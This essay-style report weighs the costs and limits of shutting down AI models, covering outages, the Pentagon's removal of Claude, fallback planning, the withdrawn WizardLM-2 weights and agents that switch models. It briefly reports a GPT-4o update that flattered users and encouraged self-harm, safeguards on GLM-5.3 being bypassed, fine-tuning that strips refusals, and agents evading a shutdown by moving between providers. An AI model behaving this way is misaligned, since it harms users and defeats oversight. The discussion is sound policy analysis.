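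Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found a smaller effect among private investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors' trades were normally correlated with the sentiment AI tools detected in the news, but that this correlation disappeared during outages.

The trading studies are good evidence that people depend on ChatGPT, but they provide little evidence of how much money that dependence is worth. A 10% fall in trading doesn't mean that anyone lost 10%. An investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT to come back may lose nothing, or may even avoid a bad trade.

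### How much interruption users already absorb

Wu's registry also shows roughly how often the services fail. The table counts disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected software developers from January 2025 to October 2026. The last two columns are derived from Wu's totals.

| Company | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length | Hours per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours | About 460 |
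| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours | About 490 |

Anthropic's 460 hours of disruption a year add up to about 19 days, slightly more than the 18 days Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. The two are hardly equivalent, though, because a disruption recorded in the registry may affect only one model or make only some requests fail, and users get the service back within hours.

Outages can be partial, as Claude's was on 5 June 2026. Errors began on five models at 15:08 UTC. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, Sonnet 4.6 after an hour and a quarter, and Opus 4.5 last, after 2 hours and 21 minutes. A customer whose software could switch between Claude models might have lost less than 20 minutes of service.

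On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, errors again hit several models and affected Anthropic's apps, API and coding tool. Anthropic began investigating at 14:19 UTC and identified the problem six minutes later. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) appeared while the company was still applying the fix, and does not give the cause of the errors or how long they lasted.

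Outages have probably become more common. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which user reports of problems with a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Because these counts rely on user reports, a fast-growing service would pass the threshold more often in 2026 even if it was no less reliable, if Ookla took the median over the whole period.

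Frequent short outages give customers a reason to prepare. VPNCentral advises them to retry failed requests, queue work that isn't urgent and consider sending some tasks to another provider. A firm that does all this is already paying part of the ongoing cost of being prepared for a shutdown. But queues and retries help only if the model is back soon, and after two weeks without it the queued work would still be unfinished.

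### Whether a long shutdown costs more or less per hour

The evidence doesn't support estimating the cost of a shutdown by multiplying the cost of an hour's outage by the shutdown's length. Most of the outages lasted hours, and even the Italian ban lasted only four weeks. Users expected service to return, so many could wait instead of rebuilding their products or hiring staff. Other AI tools also kept working. Wu's daily estimates can't show whether multiplying is valid, because the statistical model assumes that each extra hour of outage has the same proportional effect.

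People adapt to an outage by switching to another model, going back to older methods or dropping the least valuable tasks, which lowers the cost per hour. The Italian data only weakly support this. Compared with the week before the ban, output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second and 0.7% lower in the third, but then 7.4% lower in the fourth. Only the first week's fall is statistically significant at the 5% level, and some of the recovery may have come from people using VPNs.

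Backlogs have the opposite effect, because the total delay grows faster than the length of the shutdown. A hypothetical support team receives 90 requests a day and can handle 100 with AI but only 60 without it. Its backlog grows by 30 requests a day during a shutdown and shrinks by only 10 a day afterwards, so each day of shutdown takes three days to work off. If the shutdown lasts d days, the requests will have waited a combined total of 60d² days by the time the team catches up, so doubling the length of the shutdown quadruples the total delay.

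Now suppose that after five days the team finds a substitute that lets it handle 90 requests a day. The backlog then stays at 150 until the model returns.

| Length of shutdown | Delay per day of shutdown, no substitute | Delay per day of shutdown, substitute after 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 60 | 60 |
| 5 days | 300 | 300 |
| 10 days | 600 | 225 |
| 20 days | 1,200 | 188 |

(Delay is in request-days: one request waiting for one day.)

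For work that can wait, the daily cost of a shutdown keeps rising unless customers find a substitute, in which case it rises at first and then falls. The total cost of a long shutdown therefore depends mostly on whether they find one and how soon. The pattern is different for work that cannot wait, because a missed deadline or sale is lost at once and leaves no backlog.

If a large developer's models shut down, its rivals may not have enough capacity to replace them. If a developer that served 30% of all AI requests stopped, its rivals would have to handle 43% more requests than usual to absorb the demand. If they could handle only 15% more, they could take about a third of the displaced requests, and their own customers would probably see more errors too. The chips that had run the stopped model would be free, but moving a rival's model onto them would take time.

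AI companies already run out of capacity. Overload accounts for 19% of the disruptions in Wu's registry that have a stated cause, although companies omit the cause from 95% of their status reports. GitHub had a similar failure in 2026, when several of its services were down for more than seven hours. Monthly code changes on the site had doubled in about four months, and one component could not keep up, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. After a sudden shutdown, the extra traffic would reach rivals within minutes rather than months.

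A developer can reduce the disruption to customers by telling them early how long a shutdown is likely to last. If the support team knew on the first day that the model would be gone for 20 days, and had its substitute working after two days instead of five, the total delay would fall by about 65%. Customers usually do better to wait out an outage, but at first they may not be able to tell one from a shutdown. In June 2026, Anthropic could not have told customers how long to plan for, because Fable 5's return date depended on the government.

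## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its staff and contractors to stop using Claude. Claude was then the only frontier model on its classified networks. The department announced that it had finished removing Claude on 5 October.

The Pentagon had to replace Claude permanently and during a war, whereas customers in an outage can wait for service to return. Its experience is therefore the best available evidence of how long a critical service needs to change models. It is much weaker evidence of the damage from losing a model overnight, because Anthropic remained willing to supply Claude during the changeover.

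### The contract dispute

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

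The department held that a supplier should not restrict the lawful use of a critical capability. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, worried that a model might stop working in the middle of a mission. Anthropic answered that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

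On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to comply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. No American company had received the label before, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

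### Where the military used Claude

Court documents and named officials confirm several facts about the Pentagon's use of Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an appeals court order of 8 April, in which the court wrote that the department used Claude "in connection with various military operations". Michael has confirmed that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting.

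Reports of Claude's more dramatic uses rely mainly on unnamed sources. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was used in the raid on Nicolás Maduro. CBS News and the BBC reported that it was used in the war with Iran to sift intelligence and, according to the BBC, to help identify possible targets. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, discusses replacing the products in use in Iran operations. This is the closest thing to official confirmation, though the mention of Iran may be Bloomberg's wording and not Stanley's.

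The department also told officials to remove Claude first from systems supporting nuclear weapons and missile defence. That order doesn't show that Claude was running in any of them. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If so, losing it would mostly have slowed analysis. That can still be serious in a war, but people can do at least some of the work by hand.

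### Seven months instead of six

The deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) obtained several of the memos.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline it set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
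| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | – |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies contractors | 1 September |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved | End of September |
| 5 October | The department says it has stopped using Claude | – |

The April memo dropped the earlier description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. It came a week after a judge suspended the designation, so the reasons for the extra four weeks were probably more legal than technical.

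Seven months is less than some people had predicted. Before the ban, Defense One's sources thought classified users might wait three months or more for a comparable tool, and replacing the capability could take a year or longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026).

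It is unclear when the work ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports that people familiar with the matter told the BBC the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the last 10% included some operational work outside Maven. Michael had reason to describe the move as smooth, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors, who may have had their own preferences.

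The announcement also leaves open whether the substitutes do everything Claude did. A department can meet a removal deadline by giving up some tasks, and in March one official told Reuters that staff were already searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Civilian agencies removed Claude far faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Many agencies seem to have needed only to close a website or an account. But on 2 March the health department was still asking staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. An organisation can therefore stop using a model within hours if it is prepared to do without it, and the seven months reflect the time needed to replace Claude rather than to stop using it.

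### What slowed the replacement

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model is easy. Getting permission to use it on a classified network is harder. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting, and both the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally. A defence official told Defense One that Claude reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the department's joint cloud computing.

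The department hurried this stage. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May it had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Agreeing to use them is not the same as having them working, but nine weeks is fast for an organisation where, Kahn says, installing Microsoft Office takes months. The department could move quickly because it approves its own software. A bank or hospital that answers to an outside regulator may not be able to.

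Maven also contained prompts and workflows that people had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude, which is difficult when one firm's product contains another's. The Air Force Research Laboratory's formal notice reached them 132 days after Hegseth's announcement, when more than 60% of the time to the final deadline had passed, although some had heard earlier. The laboratory gave them until 1 August to report their use of Claude and one more month to remove it.

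Staff had to relearn their work too. People who use one model for months learn which of its answers need checking. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. She expects the heaviest users of Claude to be the most exposed, since they had built the most around it.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the removal, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. Contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. A shutdown for safety reasons would leave less room for such delay, because no one could keep using a model that had stopped running.

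Opinions of the substitutes changed over the period. In March a contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael is not neutral, but rivals had released better models since March, so both he and the contractor may have been right. A service that lost its model overnight would have to use whichever substitute was available that day.

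No official figure for the cost of the changeover has appeared. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly through customers who also work for the government.

### What the courts decided

The designation rested on two laws, and a different court reviewed its use of each. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Neither decision required the department to use Claude. In Washington, the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal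 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and on 27 October Anthropic announced a new discount agreement with the government that covers them.

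In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see into, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from that argument.

A full shutdown by Anthropic would presumably have missed these copies. That protects the military from suddenly losing the model. But if a model on a classified network turned out to be dangerous, the developer could only ask the department or its contractors to stop it, and whether it was stopped in time would depend on them.

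### Exit plans and contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for this kind of loss by having an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A hosted model that screens payments for fraud would almost certainly count.

The firm has to identify an alternative and plan how to move the service and its data there, or bring the work in-house. It must document the plan, review it from time to time, and test it as thoroughly as the firm's size and risk require. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for an adequate transition period.

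The Pentagon had a transition period, which suits a commercial dispute or a supplier in decline. This arrangement fails in an emergency shutdown, because the supplier cannot safely keep running the model. Anthropic's customers had no transition period when Fable 5 became unavailable in June. A bank whose plan assumes six months of continued service has not planned for an emergency shutdown, and it would be wise to also test its first day without the model.

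Some firms now ask for shutdown terms when they buy AI. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, explains in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that customers want to be able to halt a supplier's AI if it misbehaves inside their systems, because they cannot unplug something that runs on another company's servers. That right doesn't help customers whose model has been shut down, who need terms on notice, continued service and help with moving to another model. Developers want the right to withdraw a model immediately. A contract could meet both needs by promising a transition period for ordinary retirements and, for emergencies, a named fallback model that the customer has already tried.

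### What a tested fallback costs

A fallback needs a second supplier, prompts adapted to the other model, a set of test cases and staff who have used it for real work. Published figures for these costs are hard to find, so the following example is invented. A firm gains $100,000 per working day from its AI model and would need 60 working days to build a substitute from nothing. With a tested fallback, it loses the full benefit for one day, then 20% of it for the other 59. A second firm is a tenth of the size, but its fallback costs nearly a third as much as the first firm's, because much of the testing takes the same effort whatever the firm's size.

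| | Large firm | Small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss without a fallback | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Loss with a fallback | $1.28 million | $128,000 |
| Yearly cost of keeping the fallback | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly chance of losing the model at which it pays | 4.2% | 12.7% |

The estimated probability of loss that justifies buying the fallback is three times as high for the small firm as for the larger one. The fallback also covers ordinary outages, which strengthens the case for both firms to buy it.

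This fits the view of Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, who argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that large companies can afford a range of models while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few. This is an informed opinion. The closest survey, by the software company Kiteworks, found that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organisations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent. That figure covers stopping an agent rather than carrying on without a model, and ITPro doesn't break it down by organisation size. It is not known how many small organisations have a working fallback, but most probably do not.

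### Whether dependence is a reason not to shut down

One could read the Pentagon case as a warning against shutdowns. The department called Anthropic an unacceptable risk but kept using Claude for seven months, including in a war, because it had no replacement ready. Its rules allowed exemptions for critical missions with no alternative. If the world's best-funded military could not manage without a model, perhaps nobody should be able to take one away from a hospital or a power grid.

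That argument has some force when the evidence of danger is weak, but much less in a catastrophe. In the first break-even example, one activation would have to cost $25 billion, 125 times the assumed amount, before stopping did more harm than good. The Pentagon's behaviour is also weak evidence of how it would treat a real danger. Judge Lin concluded that the department never genuinely feared sabotage, and it was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic the day after the formal designation.

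The other reading is that the department should have paid for a substitute earlier, and Michael broadly agrees. He told Fortune (2026) that the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how far they depended on one supplier, and he said in September that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without a dispute. The department had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, on the same scale as Anthropic's, but it had not put their frontier models on its classified networks. It later had to pay for approval and integration anyway, and to do both quickly during a war.

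The second reading is better because the cost of a shutdown depends on what users have prepared. If an emergency is expected once in 100 years and a false alarm once in ten, a developer would shut down its model 0.11 times a year on average. For every $100 million that fallbacks cut from the cost of a shutdown, they would save an average of $11 million a year, $10 million of it from false alarms.

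Customers will probably still buy too little of this protection if the choice is left to them. A hospital that keeps a tested fallback pays the full cost, but others share the benefit, because the developer can stop a dangerous model sooner when fewer services would fail as a result. This is an argument for extending exit-plan rules like the EU's beyond finance, with some public help for small organisations, which would find the fixed costs hardest to afford.

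## Open-weight models that their developers withdrew

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has them, whereas Anthropic knew who ran the copies of Claude at the Pentagon that it could not switch off. In April 2024, Microsoft tried to withdraw an open-weight model a few hours after releasing it, but people were still downloading copies more than two years later.

### WizardLM-2

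A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2, a family of three language models, on 15 April 2024. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral AI. In the team's own tests, it performed nearly as well as a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which put it near the frontier at the time. The team released the weights of the 8x22B model and the much smaller 7B model on Hugging Face under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, and promised to release the third model, 70B, within days.

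Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority reported that the team apologised on 16 April for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already copied the weights and put them back online. The file history of one re-upload, on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page, begins on 16 April, the day after the announcement. Other users made compressed versions that need less memory. One, on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* page, takes up about 80 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive.

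OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, kept serving the 8x22B model after Microsoft withdrew it. It also had the testing firm Vijil run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft's team had missed. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*, the model scores 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mistral model it was based on. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a good result, and a toxicity test doesn't measure more serious dangers. But if the scores are right, Microsoft withdrew a model that was less toxic than the Mistral model, which anyone could still download.

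The team said it would release the models again after testing, but in June 2026 its Hugging Face account still listed no public models. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for the unofficial copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

People could also use the model without downloading it. In October 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies running AI models, still listed it at $0.62 per million tokens. No company there has served it since 18 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page. The page gives no reason, but weak demand for a model two and a half years old seems likelier than a late response to the takedown.

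The stop time therefore depends on which copies count. Microsoft's own copies stopped after a few hours, the hosted copies on OpenRouter stopped after about 31 months, and the downloaded copies have never stopped.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

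### Why recall fails

A set of weights is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has a copy can run it offline. Unlike the research jobs that OpenAI's Control Room stops, a downloaded model sends the developer no requests that the developer could refuse. A developer could ship a licence check or a safety filter with the weights, but users can delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version.

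Asking people to delete their copies is unlikely to work either, because anyone who keeps one can upload it again. If 1,000 people had the weights and each independently had a 99% chance of complying, about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000.

A search for exact copies of a withdrawn model will miss its derivatives, because compressing a model, merging it with another or training it further changes the file. Developers can plant a hidden signature in the weights, and researchers have built statistical tests for whether one model descends from another. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such signals are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even a perfect signature would only show the developer that a copy exists.

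Microsoft has little legal recourse over WizardLM-2, because the Apache licence grants rights that the licensor cannot revoke. A developer that used a stricter licence might try copyright claims against websites that host copies. But lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

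### What a takedown still does

Taking a model off the main hosting websites makes it harder to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Someone who wants to make abusive images on a whim may give up if the first search fails, but a criminal group or an intelligence service will keep looking.

WizardLM-2 is a poor test of this, because Microsoft doesn't seem to have pursued the copies. The unofficial copy is on the website from which Microsoft removed the original. According to OctoAI, the withdrawal also set off a surge of interest among people who assumed the model must be toxic. A determined campaign against re-uploads would probably have kept more people from getting the model.

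The withdrawal seems to have worked completely for the 70B model. The team had promised its weights but not yet posted them, so Microsoft could still stop the release.

Takedowns may work better for the largest open-weight models, because few people own the hardware to run them. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 750 gigabytes of memory. Most users of such a model depend on a hosting company, so most of its use would end if the main hosts dropped it. An attacker could still rent machines and load a private copy. California's SB 1047 would have addressed this only for the largest rentals.

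### The price of keeping the weights

*Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, leaves open-source models out of its framework because the restrictions it proposes are "largely unenforceable" for such models. Its first recommendation to developers is to keep control of access. A developer that wants to be able to shut a model down fully therefore has to withhold the weights, and for as long as it does, people lose everything they would have done with them.

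Open weights are useful for research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that outsiders who can only send requests to a model cannot examine its internal workings, which limits how deeply they can check its safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open weights in some of its safety work. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, independent researchers could, for the first time in a while, study the internal workings of a model close to the frontier without asking permission.

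Open weights also put pressure on prices. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and its Chinese rival Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Part of what users save is income that closed developers lose, so the saving isn't all a gain to society.

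Privacy is another reason to run a model on one's own servers. A hospital that does so sends no patient data to the developer, so it avoids data-retention rules like the one for Fable 5.

The best argument for openness is that Fable 5's customers and the Pentagon each had a model taken away. No government or supplier can do that to a firm that has its own copy of the weights. AISI counts this among the real benefits of open models, because users can depend on a model that the provider can't change or retire. In the break-even test, false alarms about an open-weight model cause no losses, because nobody can shut the model down in response.

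Open-weight models can also help people defend computer systems. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to closed frontier models for help, but safeguards blocked its requests, according to @IT. It instead used a GLM model that had no such limits.

Many companies support open models, whether from conviction or because they profit from them. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American firms from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so it gains when more people can run them. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, also signed.

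Nobody seems to have estimated what withholding one model's weights costs everyone else. If it were $1 billion a year, adding that to the $70 million in the first break-even example would raise the break-even chance of an emergency from 0.28% a year to 4.3%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would publish. But publishing also raises the chance of an emergency, because anyone can strip out the safeguards. It is also irreversible, while a developer that waits can still publish later. For an ordinary model, the benefits of openness probably outweigh losing the ability to shut it down. I would not expect them to for a model that can plan and carry out serious attacks, and the case for withholding is stronger the less the developer knows about what the model can do.

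### How long withholding lasts

A closed developer's ability to shut down its model matters less once somebody else publishes an equally capable one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

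Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity tend to be longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 more than four months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

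| Source | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The lag may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models lag by up to nine months, because the United States has tightened access to advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to imitate.

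Anthropic used the lag deliberately. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 came out within five months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and other tests show a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models. Even so, a head start of a few months clearly helped the defenders.

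The effect on the break-even test can be large. Suppose a closed model stays in service for 18 months and an open-weight model matches it after six. If the danger is misuse, shutting down the closed model prevents little harm in the last 12 months, because attackers can use the open-weight one. On average, a shutdown then avoids a third as much harm, and the break-even chance of an emergency rises from 0.28% to about 0.86% a year. This doesn't apply to a fault specific to one model, such as a tendency to escape from test environments, because a rival model wouldn't necessarily have it.

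### Substitutes for recall

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service in mid-August 2026 and withheld the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

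Such a delay is cheap. If openness is worth $1 billion a year, delaying it by two weeks costs about $38 million, and the developer can still stop the model during that time. But a staged release is a safeguard only if the developer is prepared to cancel the next stage, and Z.ai had already announced roughly when it would release the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The security firm Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

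Staged release is riskier if early users get the model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, and within weeks someone posted a copy on a public file-sharing network.

Another approach is to let outsiders do more with a model that stays on the developer's servers. Customers can already train their own versions of some hosted models. Casper and colleagues also discuss running some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. The developer could then stop the model by switching off its part. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which makes the model slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encrypting the whole model so that it runs only with the developer's help works for models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has more than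 10,000 times as many. Tying a model to approved hardware requires special chips that many users don't have.

These substitutes all keep the supplier involved, so none makes users independent of it. Hosted access with deeper tools could still restore a good part of the research benefit, and is probably the best substitute for a model too dangerous to publish.

The remaining option is to publish the weights but build in safeguards that survive modification. Developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests or to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but an attacker can reverse this with a series of small fine-tuning steps. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them.

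Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with information about biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning attacks. But such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper.

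Filtering looks least promising for cybersecurity, because attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called technical safeguards for open-weight models immature, and the results on GLM-5.3 give little reason to revise that judgment. For now, developers can attack their own safeguards before release. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, the only frontier open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues could find published tests of this kind. Such tests can't make a release reversible, but they can show a developer that a model shouldn't be released.

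### Agents that change models

Shutting down a model can also fail to stop an agent that uses it, even when every copy of the model is under control. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that stores the agent's instructions and memory, sends requests to the model and carries out the actions it returns. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If OpenAI cuts it off, it can switch to Anthropic, then to Google, and finally to a Chinese model.

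OpenRouter, an ordinary commercial service, already offers more than 500 models from over 80 providers, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter*. It switches automatically when one fails, as LLM Reference's *WizardLM-2 8x22B on OpenRouter* describes. Customers need this fallback in an outage, and it makes a shutdown less disruptive for a hospital, but it also lets a criminal's agent keep running.

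How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. If one model has developed bad behaviour in training, moving the agent to another model may well end the problem, although the new model will take over the old one's notes and unfinished tasks. If a person has told the agent to steal data, any capable model without strong safeguards can carry out the instruction.

Stopping such an agent requires several suppliers to act. If it can use five, and each independently has a 90% chance of spotting and blocking it, all five will succeed only 59% of the time. Suppliers could improve these odds by sharing warnings about dangerous accounts, but they would have to verify their customers' identities and would sometimes block innocent customers. If the agent can also run a downloaded model, even perfect cooperation among suppliers won't stop it. Responders would then have to find the machines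 running the harness, or cancel the passwords and payment accounts that the agent uses.

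## The shutdown bills before Congress in 2026

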